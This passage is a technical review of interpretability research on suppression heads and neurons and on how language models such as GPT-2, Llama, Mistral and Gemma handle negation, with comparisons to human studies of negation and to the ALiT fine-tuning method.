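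Suppression neurons are related to suppression heads, but researchers identify them by their output alone. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) defines them as neurons that lower the logits of a set of related tokens, such as years or tokens containing an open parenthesis. In GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, neurons that promote tokens become more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. They propose that the last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed.

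Like L10H7, suppression neurons seem to respond to what is plausible. A neuron that lowers the logits of years is far more active when the next token is a year, so its activity is poor evidence that the text has ruled years out.

### Why does training produce suppression?

McDougall and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why a model would raise a token's logit in one place and lower it in another, but they describe these reasons as speculative.

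The first idea, hedging, is that suppression stops a model from being overconfident. L10H7 spreads probability over more tokens, while most heads concentrate it, and it stands out among GPT-2 small's heads for reducing overconfidence. But this could be a side effect of a head that formed for another reason.

The second possibility is that suppression corrects indiscriminate copying. Many words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to copy them too readily. Later heads could then learn to lower the probability of copied words that don't fit the context. If so, suppression should develop together with copying or after it.

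The third reason applies to models such as GPT-2 that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. Sharing the matrix tends to make a model predict the current token again, and suppression could counteract that. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still have suppression heads, though McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression was weaker in Pythia.

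Dahiya and Blondin followed the naming task through training, which bears on the second reason. Early on, Pythia models go through a period when they choose the wrong name more often than the right one. The 160M model was at its worst after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, when it chose the right name in only 32% of sentences, even though it was still getting better at predicting text in general. Nine other training runs of the same model size had a similar dip.

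At that point, some heads were already copying the repeated name. When the researchers changed the name at its first mention, as seen by these heads, their output shifted towards the new name. The later suppression head was almost inactive:

| Pythia-160M | Worst point | 1,000 steps later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression head's attention to the second mention of the repeated name | 0.9% | 84.9% | 93.4% |
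| Its direct effect on that name's logit (before final rescaling) | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |

To test whether the missing suppression mattered, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the improvement the model made by the end of training. The figures were 68% for the 410M model and 41% for the 1B model. Two GPT-2 models from separate training runs also had a head that later suppressed the repeated name but had almost no effect early on.

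This order fits the idea that suppression corrects copying. In the small list-sorting model studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), however, the copying and suppressing heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's result, which is closer to the hedging idea. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* offers a similar explanation for neurons. Many of them promote or suppress the same group of tokens, and their combined effect may give a better-calibrated probability than any one of them could.

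Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may be useful only once a model has begun to copy, or the order may come from the training data. They suggest changing the data or interfering with copying during training, then measuring how suppression develops.

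## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

A suppression head such as L10H7 lowers the logits of words that are already in the text. The prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" does not contain the words to avoid, such as "frog" and "newt", so the model has to infer them.

Zhou and colleagues test whether models process "not an amphibian" by suppression or by construction. In suppression, the model lowers the logits of amphibian names. In construction, it builds a vector for "not an amphibian" that raises the logits of answers such as "dog".

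### Why adding up the words fails

Neither hypothesis works if each word contributes to the logits separately. Take the gap between two logits, "dog" minus "frog". Suppose that the words common to all the prompts below contribute *c* to this gap, "not" contributes *n*, "amphibian" contributes *a* and "mammal" contributes *m*. To answer all four prompts correctly, a model needs the following:

| Prompt | Better answer | Requirement |
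|---|---|---|
| An animal that is an amphibian is a | frog | *c* + *a* < 0 |
| An animal that is a mammal is a | dog | *c* + *m* > 0 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | dog | *c* + *n* + *a* > 0 |
| An animal that is not a mammal is a | frog | *c* + *n* + *m* < 0 |

The plain prompts require *m* to be larger than *a*, and the negated prompts require the reverse. No fixed values can satisfy both conditions, so some component has to respond to "not" and "amphibian" together. This applies to suppression as well as construction, because a head that lowered the logits of amphibians whenever "amphibian" appeared would also spoil the answer to the plain prompt.

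### Following "not" through Llama and Mistral

Zhou and colleagues traced this combination in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both without instruction tuning. They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The plain prompt in each pair has "indeed" instead of "not", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a".

Zhou and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian", and fitted a simple classifier that separates negated prompts from plain ones along one direction. By layer 4 of 32, the classifier was almost always right on prompts outside its training set, so attention has already brought information about "not" to the phrase by then. But the vector at that point may be little more than the sum of "not" and "amphibian", as the researchers acknowledge. If so, later layers still have to combine the two.

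To find the layers that carry the result from the phrase to the end of the prompt, the researchers restricted attention at the final position, a few layers at a time. In those layers, each head could attend only to the current token and the first token, which carries no meaning. These two tokens normally receive almost 80% of the attention at that position, so the restriction disturbs the model less than it might seem. Restricting attention around layer 14 of Llama sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. Copying attention outputs from the plain prompts into the negated ones also pointed to the middle layers in both models. Restricting attention around layer 17 of Llama raised accuracy, because some heads there promote the original answer.

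Under the logit lens, the highest-scoring tokens in these attention outputs included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for places not near the ocean. When the prompt excluded Europe, the lowest-scoring tokens included "europe" and "Europeans".

To count such cases, Zhou and colleagues took the ten highest tokens from each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, pick out any related to "not Y". It found at least one in more than 80% of the examples. Among the lowest tokens, it found at least one related to Y in more than 30% of the examples. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the models use both mechanisms and that construction matters more.

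The 80% figure comes from a lenient test, in which an example counts if just one of 90 tokens qualifies. The annotator was supposed to ignore weak connections, but the worked example in its instructions accepted "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable", since what does not decompose remains. Chance matches are also more likely for "not Y" than for Y, because "not a gas" fits a far wider range of words than "gas" does. Zhou and colleagues ran the annotation only on negated prompts. Running the same count on the plain prompts would be a useful control, because "solid" often appears near "gas" in ordinary text, so attention might also favor it after "indeed a gas".

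In Llama, MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 then turn the content of the attention output into an answer. The researchers broke down the output of these MLPs with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. One feature, active on a prompt about things that are not gases at room temperature, favored "metal", "silver" and "metallic". Another favored "Windows" and ".exe" on a prompt about operating systems that are not open source.

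Construction predicts features like these, but the researchers found few of them. They inspected about 50 features for each of about 20 prompts, roughly 1,000 in all, and could interpret 13, spread over 8 prompts. In the other prompts, either the features made no sense or the autoencoder reproduced the MLP's output too poorly to be useful. The tokens that the features made less likely were mostly uninterpretable, which fits the view that suppression plays a smaller role than construction.

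### A shared signal in Gemma

Yoon and colleagues studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in four instruction-tuned models and did most of their analysis on Gemma 3 12B. They used only cases in which the model had replaced its original answer with a suitable alternative, so their results describe only negation that the model handled correctly.

Their main measure is the log-probability of the alternative minus that of the original answer. Inserting "not" increases this difference, and the researchers report what percentage of the increase an intervention undoes. At 100%, the difference returns to its value for the question without "not".

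The researchers first replaced the information that attention carries between particular groups of words. The direct route from "not" to the end of the prompt had an effect of only 1.3%. The route from "not" to the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", had its largest effect, 15.1%, in layers 8 to 11. The route from those words to the end of the prompt peaked at 21.9% in layers 22 to 25. So in Gemma, as in Llama and Mistral, information about "not" seems to reach the end of the prompt mostly through other words. The researchers tested each route separately, and some of the remaining words in the prompt had an equally large effect, so these routes don't necessarily form a single chain.

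The researchers took the vector at the end of each negated prompt and subtracted the vector at the end of its plain version. They compared these differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. At layer 22, the average similarity between a question's difference and the mean difference was 0.853. The answers to these questions include cities, people and colors, yet "not" shifts the vector in much the same direction for all of them. If the shift already specified a replacement such as "Paris" or "blue", the directions should differ more. The shift could still contain some specific content, because only about 73% (0.853²) of the squared length of a difference with this similarity lies along the shared direction.

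Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the vector at the end of a negated question, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The outputs of later attention layers and MLPs also moved back towards their values for the plain question. The effect was much weaker in two of the other models:

| Model | Layer | Gave the original answer before removal | Gave the original answer after removal |
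|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% |

The sample was meant to contain only changed answers, so the figures before removal should have been zero. They are above zero, so the increase after removal matters more than the final percentage.

In Llama, the effect of removing the signal depends on the layer. Removing it at layer 24 did nothing, but in a separate experiment on factual questions, removing it at layer 14 undid 21% of the gap. Zhou and colleagues had found that attention around layer 14 carries the result of negation in the version of this model without instruction tuning. The two studies used different prompts and methods but agree on the depth at which "not" affects the answer. Components between layers 14 and 24 have probably already responded to the signal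 by layer 24, which would explain why removing it there did nothing. This explanation doesn't work for Qwen, where removal at layer 16 also had little effect.

### What the signal changes

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the heads and neurons that respond to the signal. They ranked heads by how much "not" changed their attention, and neurons by how much their response to "not" favored the alternative. They tested the top-ranked ones by running the negated question with those components set to their values from the plain question. The table shows the average effects in Gemma 3 12B. A change of 0.69 in log-probability doubles or halves the probability.

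| Change made during the negated question | Log-probability of the original answer | Log-probability of the alternative | Share of the gap undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what head L31H13 takes from words like "Spain" | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
| Restore the top five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Restore the top 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Restore both the heads and the neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
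| Double the neurons' response to "not" | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

Randomly chosen components had little effect, about 2% for five heads and 0.1% for 256 neurons. The researchers describe three changes that together produce the new answer.

"Not" can weaken the model's retrieval of the original answer. In a question without "not", some attention heads attend to "Spain" and raise the logit of "Madrid". On factual questions that the model handled successfully, adding "not" cut head L31H13's attention to such words from 36.3% to 8.6%. The head then adds less to the logit of "Madrid". This resembles the way GPT-2 small shifts the attention of its name-mover heads away from "John" more than it resembles copy suppression, except that here there is no other name to copy.

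However, restoring this one head's contribution from words like "Spain" closed less than 1% of the gap. The 21.4% for the top five heads reflects more than weaker retrieval, because at least two of the five have another role.

Heads L25H8 and L31H12 belong to a group that attends more to phrases like "the capital of" when the question contains "not". Under the logit lens, heads in this group favor either many answers of the right kind or words for the category itself. On a question about a color, one of them favored "color", "colour" and "pigment". This stronger category information may help explain why changed answers are nearly always in the right category.

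The results for L25H8 do not fit this description well. It supported answers in the category slightly less with "not" than without it. When the researchers removed its output, the original answer became about four times as likely and the alternative lost almost 40% of its probability. Removing a head that supported every city equally would have made both answers less likely, so L25H8 must also help to exclude the original answer, directly or through later components.

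The top 1% of the neurons examined (3,533 neurons) account for 39.7% of the total estimated contribution towards the alternative. Within a category, these neurons respond to "not" by favoring similar candidates, even when the original answers differ. For example, if they favor "Paris" among cities, they push towards it whether the question excludes Madrid or Rome.

But the neurons do more than make a standard reply more likely. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response, the original answer became several thousand times less likely, while the alternative gained on it only because it fell less, to about a third of its previous probability. At least at this strength, the neurons mostly make the original answer less likely.

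To check that the signal works through these components, the researchers removed it and then restored the selected heads and neurons to their normal values for the negated question. On factual questions, this reduced the share of original answers from 56.6% to 17.4% in Gemma 3 12B. The share also fell in the other three models, and by more than when the researchers restored random components. Much of the signal's effect therefore passes through the selected heads and neurons.

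Yoon and colleagues also studied how the representation as a whole changes. Using only plain questions, they searched for a few directions that determine which answer a model prefers within a category. Copying the values along these directions from "What is the capital of France?" into the question about Spain should move the model's preference from "Madrid" towards "Paris". In Gemma 3 12B, such swaps moved the preference 32 to 38% of the way, while swaps along random directions barely moved it. In a second search, they found directions for the category itself.

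Inserting "not" left the category values largely unchanged but shifted the preference values. Within a category, the preference values shifted in a similar direction for different questions, towards the answer Gemma gives most often under negation. This is the best evidence that Gemma keeps the same kind of answer but switches to a standard reply, and it does not depend on ranking individual neurons.

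### Is "solid" constructed or just a favored alternative?

If a model answers "solid" when a prompt excludes gases, it may have built a representation of "not gas" that implies "solid". Or it may prefer "solid" to the other states of matter, whatever the prompt excludes. Varying the exclusion while keeping the subject of the prompt the same could distinguish these explanations. If the prompt says the substance is not a solid, a model that builds such a representation should favor "liquid" or "gas", but a model with a fixed preference would still favor "solid". The results from Yoon and colleagues show a fixed preference on the kind of question they tested. Zhou and colleagues do not report a matching comparison for their questions.

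Some of the examples are hard to explain as default replies. "Inland" is the opposite of "near the ocean", not a city, so it can't be the model's default city, and a later layer would have to turn it into a place name. "Solid" seems to work the same way, since it appears in attention outputs in the middle layers, and "metal" and "silver" appear in a later MLP. "America" is weaker evidence, because it could be a model's default answer to any question about continents.

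Much of the difference between the studies may come from their prompts. Being a gas or being near the ocean is a property, and properties often have an opposite or a short list of alternatives. "The capital of Spain" picks out a single city, and no word means "every city except Madrid". A model could construct an opposite where one exists and give a standard reply otherwise. This would reconcile the findings, but it needs to be tested by giving both kinds of prompt to the same model. The only model the two studies share is Llama 3.1 8B, which was instruction-tuned in one study but not in the other.

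Each method is also better at finding the mechanism that its users emphasize. Zhou and colleagues looked for suppression among the tokens that attention lowers most after "not". If a head only raises "frog" less than it would in a plain prompt, "frog" will not be among those tokens, so their count misses the weaker retrieval found in Gemma. The 30% figure may therefore understate how much models do to reject the original answer. Yoon and colleagues compare each negated question with its plain version, so they can detect lost support. But they define the negation signal as an average over many questions, which cancels out anything specific to one excluded item, as a constructed "not gas" would be.

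### Middle-layer heads in GPT-2 small

A smaller study also points to the middle layers, but its main measure is hard to interpret. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, wrote 12,000 pairs of plain and negated sentences for GPT-2 small. For each pair, they computed a Negation Effect Score:

NES = log *P*(*t* | *a*) − log *P*(*t* | *n*)

Here *t* is a target word, *a* is the beginning of the plain sentence and *n* is the beginning of the negated one. A positive score means the word is less likely after the negation.

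Al Mofael and colleagues count positive scores as failures, and by this standard the model failed on 100% of sentences about capitals. But if the target is the word that completes the plain sentence, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", then "not" should make it less likely. A positive score would then be correct, and the 100% failure rate would mean that the model responded correctly every time. A negative score would be correct only if the target fit the negated sentence but not the plain one.

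The researchers used sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", to find the most influential heads. Most were in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12, including L5H11 and L4H4. Switching them off in the negated sentence raised the score, while switching off random heads had little effect. Under the formula, a higher score means the target became even less likely, so the heads had been supporting it.

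Copying in the heads' outputs from the plain sentence raised the score further. The paper's explanation is that these outputs add evidence for the plain reading, but such evidence should make the target more likely and lower the score. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 more natural sentence pairs, switching off the heads instead lowered the score slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The study shows that a few middle-layer heads affect how GPT-2 small responds to some negated sentences, but it does not establish that they compute negation.

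### Do people process "not" differently?

Yoon and colleagues write in their introduction that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to determine what to exclude, whereas models suppress the original answer and promote a favored alternative. They cite three psychological studies for the claim about people, but only one supports it without qualification.

That study is by Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*. Participants judged sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle" while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. About 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last word, false sentences without "not" ("A sparrow is a vehicle") produced a more negative voltage than true ones. Among sentences with "not", the true ones produced the more negative voltage. The response followed the mismatch between "sparrow"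 and "vehicle" rather than the truth of the whole sentence. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people process a negation only after understanding the statement it negates. The judging task is probably not the whole cause. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* reports that true negative sentences also slow people down in experiments that don't ask them to judge whether a sentence is true.

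Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the problem was the test sentences, because people have no reason to say that a sparrow is not a vehicle. They compared natural negations, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", with odd ones, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". Raters scored the true negated sentences for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the natural ones an average of 3.9 and the odd ones 1.9. When the negation was natural, false words produced a larger brain response than true words, with or without "not", so readers had taken the negation into account immediately. When the negation was odd, true and false words produced similar responses.

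Nieuwland and Kuperberg describe their results as "at odds with a two-step account", though they allow that people may sometimes use two stages. *Informative Use of Negation*, a university research page, lists later studies with mixed results. In some, "not" doesn't affect this brain response, while in others it does when the negation is natural. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd use of negation, so people might well process it in two steps. That would make the contrast more plausible for the benchmark's questions than for negation in general.

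Whether a negated word has a ready opposite also matters. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, gave Hebrew-speaking students descriptions such as "Tom is not warm" or "Tom is not responsible" and asked whether actions fitted each description. "Warm" has an obvious opposite, "cold", but people rarely name one for "responsible". The students responded faster to actions that fitted the negated description after "not warm", but after "not responsible" they responded faster to actions typical of a responsible person, even though they correctly judged that those actions did not fit.

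Mayo and colleagues conclude that people turn a negation into its opposite when one comes easily to mind. Otherwise they store the original idea with a "not" attached, and the "not" can be lost. In a later memory test, students dropped the "not" from 38% of negated descriptions without a ready opposite and from 14% of those with one. Yoon and colleagues' account of how people process negation matches only the second kind of storage. The paper also discusses work by MacDonald and Just suggesting that a negation makes the negated concept less active in a reader's mind, so suppression may not be unique to models.

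More recent work on adjectives finds a gradual change. *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) reports that negation weakens the brain's representation of an adjective rather than reversing it. In a commentary on the study, *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) explain that people first interpret a negated adjective as if the "not" were absent, then shift towards the opposite without fully reaching it. Zhou and colleagues cite the study by Zuanazzi and colleagues as support for construction in the brain, but it does not show people building a complete opposite.

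Removing the negation signal in Gemma often brings back the original answer, so the information needed to produce that answer must still be available to later layers. Mayo and colleagues similarly describe people as remembering the original idea with a detachable "not" when a word has no ready opposite. The resemblance is loose, since the Gemma result concerns the vector at the end of a prompt and the human result concerns what people remember minutes later.

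Yoon and colleagues are more careful in their appendix, where they note that the stages of human processing need not occur in strict sequence. Their finding about models is that the favored alternative does not reliably adjust to the answer the question excludes. This is narrower than the contrast in their introduction and does not depend on it. None of the human experiments above tests whether people do better, because the participants read, judged or remembered sentences and never had to name an alternative. If people had to answer "What is not the capital of Spain?" quickly, they might also fall back on a few standard cities.

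## Why does the original answer often win, and can training change that?

Language models respond to "not" far more often than they answer negated prompts correctly. Six open models of about 7 billion parameters were tested on 648 prompt pairs from Zhou and colleagues, each with one prompt that contains "not" and one that doesn't. The models ranked the right answer above the wrong one for only 45 to 58% of the negated prompts. But adding "not" moved the logits in the right direction in 95 to 98% of pairs.

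### Sensitivity and accuracy

Both measures compare two candidate answers, such as "frog" for "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "dog" for the same prompt with "not". Let *d* be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of pairs in which *d* is above zero after "not". Sensitivity is the share in which *d* is higher after "not" than after "indeed". The invented logits below pass the sensitivity test but fail the accuracy test:

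| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 7 | 6 | −1 |

"Not" closes most of the gap, but "frog" still ranks first.

Sensitivity is the easier test because a shift of any size counts. Some of the shift may come from "indeed", which could make "frog" more likely than in a neutral sentence. Chance is not a good explanation, because fewer than one in 500 random draws of answer tokens gave as large an average shift. The choice of "frog" and "dog" isn't the main problem either. Averaging the logits over several suitable answers on each side still gave accuracies of 53 to 64% on negated prompts and 89 to 97% on plain ones.

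### Shortcut heads

Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to shortcut heads, which are attention heads in the middle-to-late layers that promote a word's usual associates, such as "frog" for "amphibian", even when the word follows "not". To test this, they blocked attention at the end of the prompt as they had when tracing negation through Llama, but in every layer from a chosen one onwards, and left the MLPs working.

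| Model | Sensitivity | Accuracy on negated prompts | Accuracy with late attention blocked | Blocked from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 97.4% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 96.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 95.2% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 97.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 95.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 97.8% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

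Blocking late attention removed 18 to 38% of the errors, depending on the model, and accuracy on plain prompts stayed close to normal. Reading the prediction from an earlier layer with the logit lens helped less. Accuracy at the best layer was 54 to 62%. That method also skips the late MLPs, some of which help turn "not Y" into an answer.

The reported gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. The experiment also blocks whole layers, so it does not identify which attention heads are harmful. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention accounts for only part of the problem.

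A similar conflict occurs when a prompt contains worked examples with wrong labels. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) found that such examples cut the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to 37.4% on text classification. Switching off its late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while switching off its late MLPs had almost no effect. Those heads copied wrong labels from the prompt, but "frog" does not appear in the negation prompts, so there the heads have to use an association that the model learned in training.

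### How the bias develops during training

An accuracy near 50% on a choice between two answers could mean that the model is guessing, or that it systematically favors the original answer and "not" overcomes this preference about half the time. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the developers' release of thousands of these checkpoints.

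Early in training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply, then recovered and levelled off. An untrained model should already score about 50% by guessing, so a sharp fall means the model must have favored the original answer for a time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that shortcut heads form at this stage, although their experiment tracked the model's answers and not the heads.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, offer an explanation for this kind of curve. A negated question requires two skills, knowing the answer to the plain question and taking the negation into account. Suppose that there are two options, that the model knows the plain answer with probability *q*, and that it acts on the negation with probability *r*. If the two are independent, then

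accuracy on negated questions = *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

With invented values, accuracy falls while the model is learning facts and rises once it has learned to use "not":

| Stage | *q* | *r* | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Knows many facts, mostly ignores "not" | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Knows more facts, usually acts on "not" | 90% | 70% | 66% |

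Zhang and colleagues developed this account to explain differences between models of different sizes, but it could also apply to a single model during training. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) followed a family of Anthropic models through training on 400 billion tokens and found that accuracy on negated questions fell at every model size.

OLMo 2 was sensitive to "not" from an early stage, which does not fit the account that a model yet to learn negation gives the same answer with and without "not" because it cannot distinguish the two questions. The word seems to have shifted OLMo 2's logits early on, but at first by too little to change the answer.

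The order in which models learn may explain why associations come first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with up to 12 billion parameters. Predictions first tracked how common each word was and then tracked progressively longer word sequences. Within the first 100 steps, they also began to correlate with how similar a word's meaning was to its context. A model relying on this similarity would favor "frog" after "amphibian" with or without "not". The study did not test negation, so this explanation is only plausible.

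### When suppression is too weak

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause of failure in the negation mechanism itself. Two patterns in the answers suggested where to look.

The first factor is the model's confidence in the original answer. On average, the six open models tested repeated that answer after "not" more often when they had given it a higher probability on the plain question. The strength of this pattern varied between models.

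The second is what they call negation bias, a model's tendency to give the same favored answer to many negated questions of one kind. A model that favors "Paris" answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" correctly but gets the same question about France wrong. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the favored one. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 34.2% of the time when the two matched and 53.2% of the time when they did not.

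This comparison is partly circular. The researchers identified the favored answer from the same outputs, including those that repeat the original answer. If "football" is the original answer to many questions about sport and the model keeps repeating it, those failures make "football" the most common answer under negation. The comparison therefore probably overstates the bias, but Gemma's internal shift towards a standard reply is separate evidence that the bias exists.

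Inside Gemma 3 12B, the mechanism operates in failures too, but more weakly. The attention that the retrieval head L31H13 gives to words like "Spain" fell less in the failures:

| | Plain question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Model changed its answer | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| Model repeated its answer | 38.1% | 17.2% |

Among 150 questions that succeeded with some forms of negation and failed with others, the head's attention after negation was still 16.2% in the failures and 8.5% in the successes, so the difference isn't simply due to the failures involving different facts.

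The researchers then strengthened the mechanism on 606 negated questions where Gemma had repeated its original answer. When they removed everything that five retrieval heads took from words like "Spain", Gemma still gave the original answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the response of 256 neurons to "not" reduced this to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. The same changes to randomly chosen components had little effect. Three other models still gave the original answer in 54 to 67% of cases after the combined change. Stronger suppression can therefore reverse many failures, but most of the benefit comes from the neurons.

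The results do not explain why confident answers are harder to exclude. If retrieval were stronger in the failures, the retrieval heads should add more support for the original answer there than in the successes when the model reads the plain question. In Gemma 3 12B, they added slightly less, and none of the four models showed the expected pattern. The extra support for confident answers must come from elsewhere, or confidence may reflect some other difference between the questions.

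### Training a stronger response to "not"

To correct the weakness, Yoon and colleagues propose Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. The method exaggerates the change that "not" already makes to the logits until another answer wins, then trains the model to produce the exaggerated version. The target logits are

target = *z*(plain) + β [*z*(negated) − *z*(plain)], with β ≥ 1

Here *z* is the original model's logits for the first token of the answer. With β = 1, the target matches the model's existing response to the negated question. Larger values of β amplify the effect of "not".

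The choice of β depends on the model's confidence, measured by the lead of the top token over the second in the plain question. The method takes the smallest β that puts some other token ahead of the original top token by at least that lead. In this invented case, β is 4:

| Token | Plain | Negated | Change | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 10 | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| Paris | 6 | 7 | +1 | 10 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 7 |

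In the plain question, "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4. The target reverses this, so "Paris" must lead by 4, which requires a total shift of 8. "Not" currently shifts the gap by 2, so β is 8 / 2 = 4. If "Madrid" had led by only 1, the existing shift of 2 would already have put "Paris" ahead by 1, and β would have stayed at 1.

ALiT works only if the model already responds to "not". If "not" leaves the logits unchanged, or shifts them in a way that could never make another token the top prediction, the method sets β to 1 and the target contains no correction. It also caps β at 20, so a very weak response to "not" may not get the full correction. These cases may be uncommon, because models that fail on a negated prompt usually shift at least slightly in the right direction.

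The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B with ALiT on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, the benchmark of short factual questions. They compared it with three existing methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to give a specific alternative, which the researchers took from another question of the same kind.
- **Unlikelihood training** lowers the probability *p* of the original answer by minimizing −ln(1 − *p*), without specifying a replacement.
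- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains the model to favor a specific alternative over the original answer.

All four methods included the same penalty for changing the model's responses to plain questions. The table shows results on new PopQA questions and on the other five benchmarks. Diversity is 100% minus the share of answers taken up by the most common one, averaged over groups of similar questions.

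| Method | PopQA: changed answer | PopQA: right category | PopQA: diversity | Others: changed answer | Others: right category | Others: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
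| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The category figures cover only changed answers, so multiplying them by the answer change rate gives the share of cases in which the model moved to a different answer of the right kind. On PopQA, this share is 96% for ALiT, 97% for supervised fine-tuning, 54% for unlikelihood training and 43% for DPO. It is 58% for the untrained model, so unlikelihood training and DPO made the model worse by this measure, although the answer change rate alone would favor DPO.

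### Why the other methods fall short

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of one answer without specifying what should replace it. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, first used it for negation, in BERT. On the largest group of facts, it reduced how often the model's top prediction was the excluded answer from 21% to 12%. For "iOS is not developed by ___", the top prediction changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft". For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", it changed from "Paris" to "vain". "Did not die in vain" is good English, so a word that isn't a place can be a reasonable way to complete the sentence, but it would not answer a question about a place.

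DPO does specify an alternative, yet answers after DPO training fell outside the category even more often. This may be because DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, which can grow while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on single prompts, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 on average, while variants such as "yes" became more likely. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could even make "Yes" more likely. Their analysis predicts more displacement when the model represents the two answers similarly, which may well be true of two cities. Yoon and colleagues did not check whether displacement occurred in their experiment.

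Supervised fine-tuning nearly always produced an answer of the right kind, but on PopQA the most common answer in each group made up 92% of the total. This is surprising because training on varied targets should spread probability across many answers. The repetition may arise because the researchers always took the most likely token, which can be the same on question after question even when the probability is widely spread. Sampling instead might restore some of the variety.

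A single standard reply is useless when the question excludes it. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8% when the original answer was also the favored one, but raised it from 53.2% to 94.8% when it was not.

The paper reports that ALiT improved both groups, to 40.2% and 67.1%. These figures are hard to square with ALiT's overall rates of 96.6% on PopQA and 85.0% elsewhere, because an average cannot be higher than every group it includes. The group figures may come from a different selection of questions or a different way of averaging. Until that is clear, the diversity scores are better evidence that ALiT avoids relying on one reply.

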